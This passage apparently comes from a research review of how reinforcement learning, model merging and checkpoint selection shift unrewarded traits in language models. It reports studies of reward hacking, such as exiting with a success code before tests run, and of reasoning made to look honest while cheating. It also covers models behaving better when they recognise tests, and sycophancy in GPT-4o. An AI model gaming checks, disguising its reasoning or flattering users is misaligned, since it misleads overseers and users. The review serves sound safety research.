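One possible reason is the amount of RL. Olmo's longest documented run lasted 2,300 steps. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes current large-scale RL as covering about a million environments, with big runs using more than 10,000 processors for weeks. The o3 run predates this description but was probably still much larger than Olmo's. Olmo 3 had also learned to reason from other models' answers before its RL began, which may have left less for RL to change.

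The models differ too. To seek reward in this sense, a model has to know that graders exist and guess what they will reward, and o3 may be better at this than a small open model. Højmark's team expects reward-seeking to grow as models learn more about their own situation.

The method itself could have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might mean only that the setup was poor. vigji published adapters, which suggests training with LoRA, whereas the o3 experiments updated all the weights. This difference is a less likely explanation, because Højmark's team used LoRA on gpt-oss-120b and still found large gaps.

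The replication therefore does not refute the result for o3, but it shows that RL on checkable tasks does not always measurably increase reward-seeking.

### Traits that did change in Olmo

Other traits that nobody rewarded did change during Olmo's RL. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measures how often the model writes that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially in SFT, fell sharply in preference tuning and rose again in RL. The 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 share the same data at every stage and differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL, which roughly doubled the rate.

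The post also cites a finding by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that such remarks inflate measured safety. Some of the 15-point rise in Olmo's safety score during extended RL may therefore come from the model recognising safety tests more often and behaving better when it does.

TU Darmstadt's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continued the RL of the smaller, 7-billion-weight Olmo model for one more pass through the same data. Instruction following and safety improved, reasoning held steady, and open-ended chat got worse. The larger Olmo model had shown the same gains and loss, so they are probably not due to chance in a single run. Both runs rewarded instruction following directly, but the decline in chat was a side effect.

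### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence against a large general effect comes from Google DeepMind, which compared Gemini models that had only SFT with the released versions. The two kinds of model scored similarly on refusals and cheating, and were about equally likely to show awareness of being in a test. These results surprised the team that ran the comparison. They differ from the results for Olmo, which talked about tests more after more RL.

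However, the model that had only SFT may still have inherited effects of RL by training on its teacher's answers, which is how Google DeepMind recommends passing on good behaviour. If RL made an earlier Gemini more likely to cheat, later models could learn to cheat from its answers before having any RL themselves. The comparison suggests that the latest round of RL added little to these traits, but it cannot show how much RL contributed over several generations.

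The tests also could not have detected the change that Højmark's team found in o3. They measure how a model behaves under ordinary conditions, but reward-seeking shows only when the model believes that its grader and its developer want different things. The released Gemini models could depend more on their beliefs about the grader than the SFT-only models do and still score the same. Applying the contrastive method to both versions would show whether they do.

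### Misalignment from reward hacking

When the reward has a loophole, RL tends to strengthen the model's tendency to exploit it. More surprisingly, other bad behaviour can develop alongside the cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own RL coding environments became misaligned in tests unrelated to those tasks.

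Outside researchers could not repeat the study because they didn't have Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open version at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave hard programming problems to two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, and the models could pass by cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could check anything.

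As in the original, the models first needed information about the tricks. In one setting, the prompt contained a description of the tricks and a request not to use them. In the other, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the tricks, and the prompt did not mention them.

With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the request. Misalignment was less consistent. In the four runs with the most extreme examples, the average over several misalignment tests was only 4.0% to 6.4%, although one run scored 27% on the Frame Colleague test.

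With the documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. Misalignment averaged 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of the 7-billion-weight model, and 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs of the 32-billion-weight model. Frame Colleague again accounted for most of the increase, with rates between 15% and 65%.

The team compared these models with controls that received identical RL but had no way to cheat. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the smaller model was weaker because its control also became slightly more misaligned. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, exposure to the documents raised the misalignment score even before RL, which Anthropic had not seen. Exposure to documents about cheating may therefore explain some of Olmo 32B's misalignment.

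The reproduction supports Anthropic's basic claim, but the effect appears smaller and less reliable in open models. Golechha and colleagues suspect that bigger models might show more misalignment, or that their models had memorised the tricks instead of learning a general willingness to cheat.

The experiments also showed a side effect that Anthropic had not described. Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps the model close to its starting version. With this penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but they more often wrote reasoning that made it look as if they were solving the problem honestly. Without it, they reasoned openly about cheating and were more misaligned in other situations. No one had rewarded misleading reasoning. It probably appeared because honest-looking reasoning was close to what the model wrote before training, so the penalty preserved it while the reward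 changed the code.

Inoculation prompting can partly prevent the wider misalignment, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that synthetic document fine-tuning does not inoculate a model in the same way.

### Good traits can spread too

In June 2026 OpenAI described the reverse case, which it called beneficial trait RL. It rewarded a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and openness about its uncertainty, and the model improved on alignment tests outside the training. Even when all the scenarios were about health, the model became less prone to deception and reward hacking in other fields. It also became harder to push into bad behaviour through prompts or harmful fine-tuning, though OpenAI has not yet isolated the reason.

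According to BestHub's summary of the work, *What Drives AI Model Evolution?*, OpenAI tested whether any extra training on polite, helpful dialogue would have the same effect. It kept the dialogues, which made up 5% of the training, but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This produced no significant improvement on ten alignment tests. If the summary is accurate, the good traits spread because of what the reward favoured, and the prompts alone were not enough.

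In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own training data. After 100 updates, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of the rewarded traits in new subjects, scored better on general alignment tests, and was more resistant to prompts that assign it a bad persona. The effect was much weaker in Inkling-2-Small and in a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to teach these newer models much, and that the models had less room to improve.

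### What random rewards reveal

RL can change a model even when the reward carries no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded OLMo 2 at random, whether or not its answers to invented arithmetic problems were correct. In some runs, the model became far better at arithmetic.

To find out whether the answers or the model was responsible, the team took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the team assigned the rewards at random. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with exactly the same rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

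| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same text and rewards, so the difference must come from the model. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had an ability it rarely used, and that training could bring out this ability without any indication of which answers were right.

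Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. A midtrained checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model produce something like mathematics, and chance rewards then strengthened that behaviour.

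Most of these gains are modest on average, and the largest come from the luckiest runs. Biologists would call some of this drift, meaning that a trait becomes more or less common by chance rather than through selection. But drift alone should produce no change on average, and the average gains are positive. One proposed explanation is that GRPO limits how far a single update can change a probability, in a way that favours what the model already tends to write. Researchers disagree about whether this explains the gains.

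*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts and on 10,000 varied prompts. Training on the maths prompts could improve performance in maths if the model already tended to give correct answers, while training on the varied prompts made the model's output more random and damaged its abilities.

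None of these experiments tracked a trait such as flattery, but they suggest that a habit a model already has can grow stronger during RL even if it is unrelated to the reward. A developer who sees such a change after one run should repeat the run with another seed before looking for a cause in the reward.

### What decides whether an unrewarded trait changes

A trait has to occur during training before RL can strengthen it, so its starting frequency should matter. Clay and colleagues tested this with a behaviour they rewarded, quoting a particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B produced the line about 3.5% of the time at first. It made no progress for some 40 updates but eventually learned to produce the line reliably. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. To rule out other differences between models, the team also used SFT to make the line more or less likely in the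 same model before RL. The model learned the line quickly if SFT had trained it to produce the line, but failed to learn it if SFT had trained it to avoid the line.

RL could teach the line even to models that almost never produced it, when the reward gave partial credit for similar text. The starting frequency alone also doesn't predict the outcome. Mao's team found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems. The same RL, which rewarded correct answers, raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in their best runs. None of the studies covered here changed the starting frequency of an unrewarded trait in a language model while holding everything else fixed.

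There is better evidence that the trait's correlation with the reward matters. Soubki and colleagues varied how often a user's hints were right, and models learned to copy the hints only when doing so was more reliable than guessing. The effect of changing OpenAI's reward while keeping the same dialogues also supports this explanation. So does *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, which trained Qwen2.5 models to give correct answers. Their accuracy rose, but their written reasoning did not reliably become more important to the answer, or clear enough for a checker to reach the answer from it. Both properties improved, with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers added them to the reward, so developers can sometimes control a trait by scoring it.

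Variety in the training environments is the least tested factor. Apollo Research's framework predicts that it favours reward-seeking, but the experiments on o3, Olmo and Gemini did not vary the number of environments independently of other factors. OpenAI's health experiment shows that narrow training can also have broad effects, at least when the reward targets a general trait like honesty.

Reward-seeking in o3 and talk of tests in Olmo both grew as RL continued, but each trend comes from a single run. More RL does not always mean more change. The internal features that Soubki's team tracked had mostly stopped changing while the model was still improving at maths. Comparing o3 with Olmo cannot settle how much the amount of RL matters, because the two also differ in size, earlier training and probably the variety of their tasks. Olmo's developers have published checkpoints from throughout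 its RL, so applying the contrastive method to each could show whether reward-seeking begins to rise late in the longer run.

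## Merging models and choosing checkpoints

Developers can change a model's traits without further training by merging the weights of several finished models, or by saving many checkpoints and releasing the best one. Olmo's developers did both when they ranked their SFT checkpoints and averaged two of them. Neither step uses training data that someone could search for an unwanted trait, and developers usually choose based on benchmark scores.

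### Adding task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights it started from:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ₀.

To merge several models that share the starting weights θ₀, a developer multiplies each model's task vector by a mixing weight λ and adds the results to θ₀:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Merging models takes no training and very little computing power. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development and notes that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards.

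The formula treats skills and traits alike. If the changes in the weights are small, the merged model's trait level is roughly

*T*(merged) ≈ *T*(θ₀) + λ₁(*g* · τ₁) + λ₂(*g* · τ₂) + …,

where *g* lists how fast the trait level rises as each weight increases. A skill follows the same formula with a different *g*. Suppose that one parent model learned maths and also became more flattering, while another learned to code and became less flattering. The changes, in percentage points, might be:

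| | Maths | Code | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| Code parent | 0 | +16 | −6 |
| Merge with both λ = 1 | +20 | +16 | +4 |
| Merge with both λ = 0.5 | +10 | +8 | +2 |

Here the code parent cancels most of the flattery. If it had no effect on flattery, merging with λ = 0.5 would reduce the maths parent's 10 points to 5 but also halve the gain in maths. Because λ₁ multiplies the whole vector, no value of λ₁ can keep the maths gain and remove the flattery.

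Merging works best if the parents started from the same weights. A network's internal units can be in any order, so two networks trained separately may compute the same thing with very different weights, and averaging them combines unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor keep its order. They also stay close to each other, which limits the damage from averaging. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two parents:

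error of the average − average of the errors ≤ (*L*/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where *L* limits how sharply the error can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents' weights. The same reasoning applies to any score that changes smoothly with the weights. If two parents are close enough together, their average should therefore have about the average of their traits, too.

### Merging with a misaligned parent

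In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that including one misaligned model in a merge can make the merged model misaligned. To address this, they generated safety data and used it to choose mixing weights for safety as well as skill.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since built 120 merged models to separate the possible causes. They started from three assistant models and added either a task vector from harmless maths training or one from a public "uncensored" version that no longer refuses requests. They tried four merging methods and five mixing weights for each combination. They then gave every merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was.

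The uncensored vector raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to as much as 61% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to as much as 54% in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger mixing weights produced larger increases. The maths vector appeared to make both models slightly safer, largely because the judges made errors in scoring requests for copyrighted text.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, both vectors raised the share of requests that got harmful answers, from 48% before merging to between 51% and 65%. The maths vector raised it nearly as much as the uncensored one, although its training included nothing harmful. The effect of a task vector thus depends on the starting model as well as on the vector. This fits the formula, because *g* differs between starting models.

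The results of all four merging methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other, even though some methods drop small changes, resolve conflicts between parent models, or delete changes at random and enlarge the rest. A developer is therefore unlikely to remove an inherited trait just by switching methods.

### A sweep of mixing weights

A developer can also merge an assistant with its own base model, which amounts to scaling down a single task vector. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to make assistants less overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 53 percentage points for Google's Gemma-3-12B assistant and only 2 points for its base model. A merged model that gave the assistant a weight of 0.4 had a gap of 22 points and was more accurate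 than either parent.

The team also ran two safety tests. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, and a lower score is safer. These are the results for Gemma, along with its scores for following instructions (IFEval) and hard maths problems (MATH):

| Weight on the assistant | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
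| 0.4 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At a weight of 0.9, the merged model followed instructions and solved maths problems almost as well as the assistant, but its ToxiGen score was 28 points lower. Qwen-2.5-7B's score also dropped suddenly, from 82.8 for the assistant to 58.1 at the same weight. If the trait had changed in proportion to the mixing weight, both models would still have scored above 80. The averaging argument therefore fails here, even though the merged model is close to the assistant and the capability scores changed gradually.

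The ToxiGen score may exaggerate the change in behaviour. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 at every weight from 0 to 0.5, which suggests that the test had reached a floor. Scores on a test with one choice per question can also change abruptly when a small shift in probabilities changes the model's answers. Measuring how much more toxic users would find the models would require ratings of their ordinary replies.

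Merging barely changed hazardous-knowledge scores, which stayed between 56.2 and 58.8 for Gemma and between 58.4 and 62.5 for Qwen, because the base model and the assistant already had similar scores.

Hu and colleagues argue that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, which they regard as a floor for safety. But Qwen's merges mostly scored a little below its base model on ToxiGen (as low as 57.8, compared with 60.3), though this difference may be noise. Their argument also concerns people who want a less safe model, whereas someone who uses a merged assistant expects it to behave like an assistant.

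### Searching for the best recipe

A developer who chose among these mixing weights by MMLU-Pro score alone would pick 0.4 for Gemma, where the ToxiGen score had already fallen to the base model's level. IFEval had also dropped by almost half at that weight, so a developer who also wanted good instruction following might pick 0.9 instead. That choice looks sensible on all the capability tests, but the ToxiGen score is 28 points lower there, which the developer would learn only by running a test like it.

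Automated methods can search far more recipes. Evolutionary merging, one of the approaches that Song and Zheng review, generates many combinations and keeps those that score best. If a benchmark is the only score, the search doesn't check for unwanted traits, so it may keep a recipe that introduces one, or it could reduce one by accident. Nobody appears to have compared the traits of merges chosen for benchmark scores alone with those of merges chosen at random from the same search, so the typical size of this side effect is unknown.

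The search can also include a trait, as Hammoud's remedy did with safety. But this requires a test for each trait the developer cares about and a new search for every merge.

### Merging selected layers

Merging can also restore a trait that fine-tuning has damaged. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced MergeAlign, which combines the task vector of a model specialized in medicine or finance with that of a general assistant. The merged models were about as safe as a strongly aligned assistant and kept their specialist knowledge.

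Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have become less safe. They begin with two LoRA versions of an assistant, one fine-tuned on the task and the other on examples of safe answers. For each layer, they compute

*V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned),

the difference between the assistant's weights and the base model's. They then project the task version's weight change onto the directions in *V*, and measure the cosine similarity between the original change and its projection. A value near 1 means that the change lies mostly along those directions. If the value falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the layer's change with a weighted average:

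Δ*W*(merged) = αΔ*W*(task) + (1 − α)Δ*W*(safe).

All other layers keep the task version's weights. The table shows results, in percent, for four models trained on the school maths dataset GSM8K. "Harmful" is the share of answers that a judge model marked as unsafe when the models were given a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Maths: original | Maths: fine-tuned | Maths: merged | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: merged |
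|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

The fine-tuned columns show that training Llama-3.1 on school maths had an unintended side effect, making the model more than twice as likely to give harmful answers. Selective merging removed this effect with almost no loss in maths performance.

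Merging whole models was a worse compromise than choosing layers. In Qwen-2.5, one such method removed about half of the added harm and lost about half of the improvement in maths. In the other three models, it removed most or all of the added harm and lost up to a third of the improvement. Choosing layers can do better because it changes parts of the task vector by different amounts, which a single mixing weight cannot do.

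Part of the benefit comes from the safety examples, regardless of how they are added. When Djuhera and colleagues added safety data to the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1, harmful answers fell to 12.5% and the maths score was 77.4%. Selective merging was slightly better on both measures.

Choosing which layers to merge also assumes that the damage is limited to a few of them. In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026), a merge made a model safer, but restoring selected layers to their original weights lowered the safety scores in most cases, so the improvement was spread over many layers. To apply selective merging to another trait, such as flattery, a developer would need two models that differ mainly in that trait, as the assistant and its base model differ mainly in safety.

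### The side effect of picking the best of many

Choosing the best checkpoint, like choosing the best merge, is selection among finished models. Suppose a developer has *n* candidates. Let *C* be a candidate's capability and *T* its trait level, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If *C* and *T* are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

*T* = *rC* + √(1 − *r*²) ε,

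where ε is the part of the trait that is unrelated to capability. It averages zero over the candidates. Picking the candidate with the highest *C* gives no information about its ε, so ε also averages zero among winners. This leaves

expected *T* of the winner = *r* × *m*ₙ,

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In the terms of the Price equation, this is the selection term when only one candidate survives.

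| Number of candidates | *m*ₙ | Expected shift if *r* = 0.1 | Expected shift if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The shift grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 100 adds less than 0.3 standard deviations when *r* is 0.3. In any single choice, luck also affects the trait more than selection does. With 10 candidates and *r* = 0.3, the winner's trait varies by almost one standard deviation around its expected value, and about one winner in three has less of the trait than the average candidate.

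Selection matters more when it is repeated. Suppose each new generation starts from the last winner, inherits its traits in full, and has the same spread among its candidates. After ten rounds with 10 candidates each, the expected shift is 4.6 standard deviations, compared with random variation of about 3. Real models probably inherit traits less faithfully, so this shift is an upper limit for these values of *r* and *n*.

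#### Noisy scores

A benchmark measures capability imperfectly. If a fraction ρ of the variation in scores reflects real differences in capability, and the rest is noise unrelated to the trait, the expected shift becomes

*r* × √ρ × *m*ₙ.

If half the variation is noise, the shift for 10 candidates and *r* = 0.3 falls from 0.46 to 0.33. The real gain in capability falls by the same proportion, from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations, so the side effect per unit of real improvement is unchanged.

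Noise that is related to the trait is worse. If a judge model gives flattering answers higher marks, selecting on its scores favours flattery even when flattery is unrelated to capability. The effect depends on the correlation between the trait and the score the developer uses, which can be high even if *r* is zero. Scores based on people's or models' preferences are therefore riskier than exact checks of maths answers. OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o in 2025 shows that such a trait can get past a developer's tests.

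#### Checkpoints from a single run

The calculation assumes that candidates are independent draws, which is roughly true of models trained with different random seeds. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent, because training changes capability and traits together. Later o3 checkpoints, for instance, were more inclined to do what they believed the grader wanted. Traits may therefore correlate much more strongly with capability among early and late checkpoints of such a run than among models that differ only by chance.

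### How much equally capable models differ

The formula gives the shift in standard deviations, so how much the shift matters in practice depends on how much the trait varies between candidates. If the standard deviation of the flattery rate is 2 percentage points, a shift of 0.46 standard deviations is less than one point, but if it is 20 points, the same shift is about nine points.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this variation can be large. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on its standard test. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated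 versions.

Another of their experiments measured something closer to a trait: gender stereotyping in BERT, an early language model. The researchers pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. In the first task, a model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then calculated how strongly the model's associations correlated with the real share of women in each profession.

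The models scored similarly on the task, from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation with real employment ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In the second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who picked one of these models by its task score would have had almost no control over how much it relied on stereotypes.

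The same experiment gives a rough estimate of *r*. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on stereotypes was 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second, and both confidence intervals included zero. With 10 candidates, these values would imply expected shifts of about 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations, so chance would have determined the trait far more than selection did.

#### Evidence from recent language models

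Similar variation appears in newer models, although few of the studies compare equally capable models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The largest gap was in a Llama model, which complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, because results also varied when the team retested a single model.

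In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of seeds and data across 150 models with a billion weights each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each dataset and two seeds for the later safety training. The dataset explained 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining seed 32%, and the safety-training seed the other 19%. About half the variation therefore came from chance differences between runs, though the confidence intervals are wide.

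Seeds mattered much less in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which measured bias in the internal activations of a Llama model. Two fine-tuning datasets produced average changes 0.38 apart, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024. One likely reason is that all these runs started from the same pretrained model, whereas the models in Chang's study came from 75 separate pretraining runs. The two datasets were also at opposite ends of a range of mixtures, so a large gap between their effects is unsurprising.

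Some side effects keep their direction across seeds but vary in size. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training meant to change a model's answering style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. Testing the same checkpoint twice changed the rate by only 0.013 points, so measurement error alone does not explain the differences. But only the largest increase was statistically distinguishable from zero.

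*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained with different random seeds varied moderately in their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. These biases varied somewhat more than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Averaging over three seeds gave more stable results.

The training method may also affect how much chance matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models to favour political parties in various proportions. The models' preferences varied less between random seeds after DPO, a common form of preference tuning, than after SFT. The paper suggests that GRPO adds randomness because the model samples its own training answers, so different seeds lead to different rewards. This fits the wide variation between seeds in Soubki's hint-copying experiment.

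Larger models may vary less from one random seed to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Since most measurements of traits come from small models, they may overstate the variation in large ones. But two models can make similar predictions on ordinary text and still behave differently in the rare situations where a trait shows.

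#### Differences that appear later

Some checkpoints differ in ways that show only after more training. According to Chang's team, branches of one pretraining run that differ only in the last 1% of their text can refuse requests differently after identical post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) offers a way to study this. It continues pretraining an early OLMo 2 checkpoint on several different collections of text, gives every branch the same SFT and preference tuning, and measures how much refusal each branch loses after SFT. The final refusal rate alone would be misleading, since a branch can refuse more often because SFT taught it more refusal or because it lost less afterwards.

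A developer who chooses a base checkpoint by benchmark score may also be choosing how well the model will retain its later safety training. Tests on the base checkpoint could miss this.

### What selection among checkpoints does in practice

There is little direct evidence on checkpoint selection. None of these studies took many candidates from a modern training run, chose the one with the highest capability score and measured how its other traits differed from the average. They do show that traits can vary widely between similar models. Among them, only D'Amour estimates how strongly a trait correlates with capability, and both estimates come from a very old model.

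The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could fine-tune one open model 50 times with different random seeds, measure each version's capability and several of its traits, and calculate each trait's correlation with capability. Repeatedly drawing 10 of the 50 models and picking the most capable would test the formula. Choosing the model on half of the benchmark questions and measuring its capability on the other half would show how much of the apparent gain was noise.

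Until then, developers can make use of the variation. Suppose *r* is 0.3 and a developer has 10 candidates. If the developer takes the three most capable and releases the one with the least of an unwanted trait, its trait level will on average be about half a standard deviation below that of a typical candidate. If the developer simply releases the most capable, it will on average be 0.46 standard deviations above. The first method gives up about half a standard deviation of capability, which is very little when the candidates' scores are as close as those of the BERT models.

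## Reports from deployed models

OpenAI has traced two unintended traits in ChatGPT after users noticed them: flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a habit of mentioning goblins in the GPT-5 series. Outsiders have also documented that many companies' models sometimes give a competitor's name as their own. These cases come from full-scale commercial training, but nobody has published results from repeating that training without the suspected cause.

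### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o case shows that a developer who chooses a release by user approval can end up with a sycophantic model. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

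OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

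An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the main signal but gains two from users' ratings. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Flattery would then be a way to earn the reward, like copying hints in Soubki's experiment, and not just a trait that happens to accompany good answers.

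The release tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

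In a New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, says that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

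OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that report "relatively thin" and compared the longer one that followed to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The longer report contains no figures for how often either version of the model flattered users. OpenAI reversed the whole update at once, so the reversal could not show which of the changes was responsible.

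OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would block a release over problems with deception or personality, even if the A/B test looked good. But users' preferences continued to influence its decisions. According to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. These users may have missed its warmth more than its flattery, but thumbs-up ratings don't separate the two.

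### The goblin habit

The goblin habit lasted much longer, and spread from one model to the next. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

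The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness, which explains part of the difference. But the habit had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying it.

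OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts on the same task that did not, which is the right test for trait hitchhiking. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to give higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned the creatures. A reward with no preference would do so in about half.

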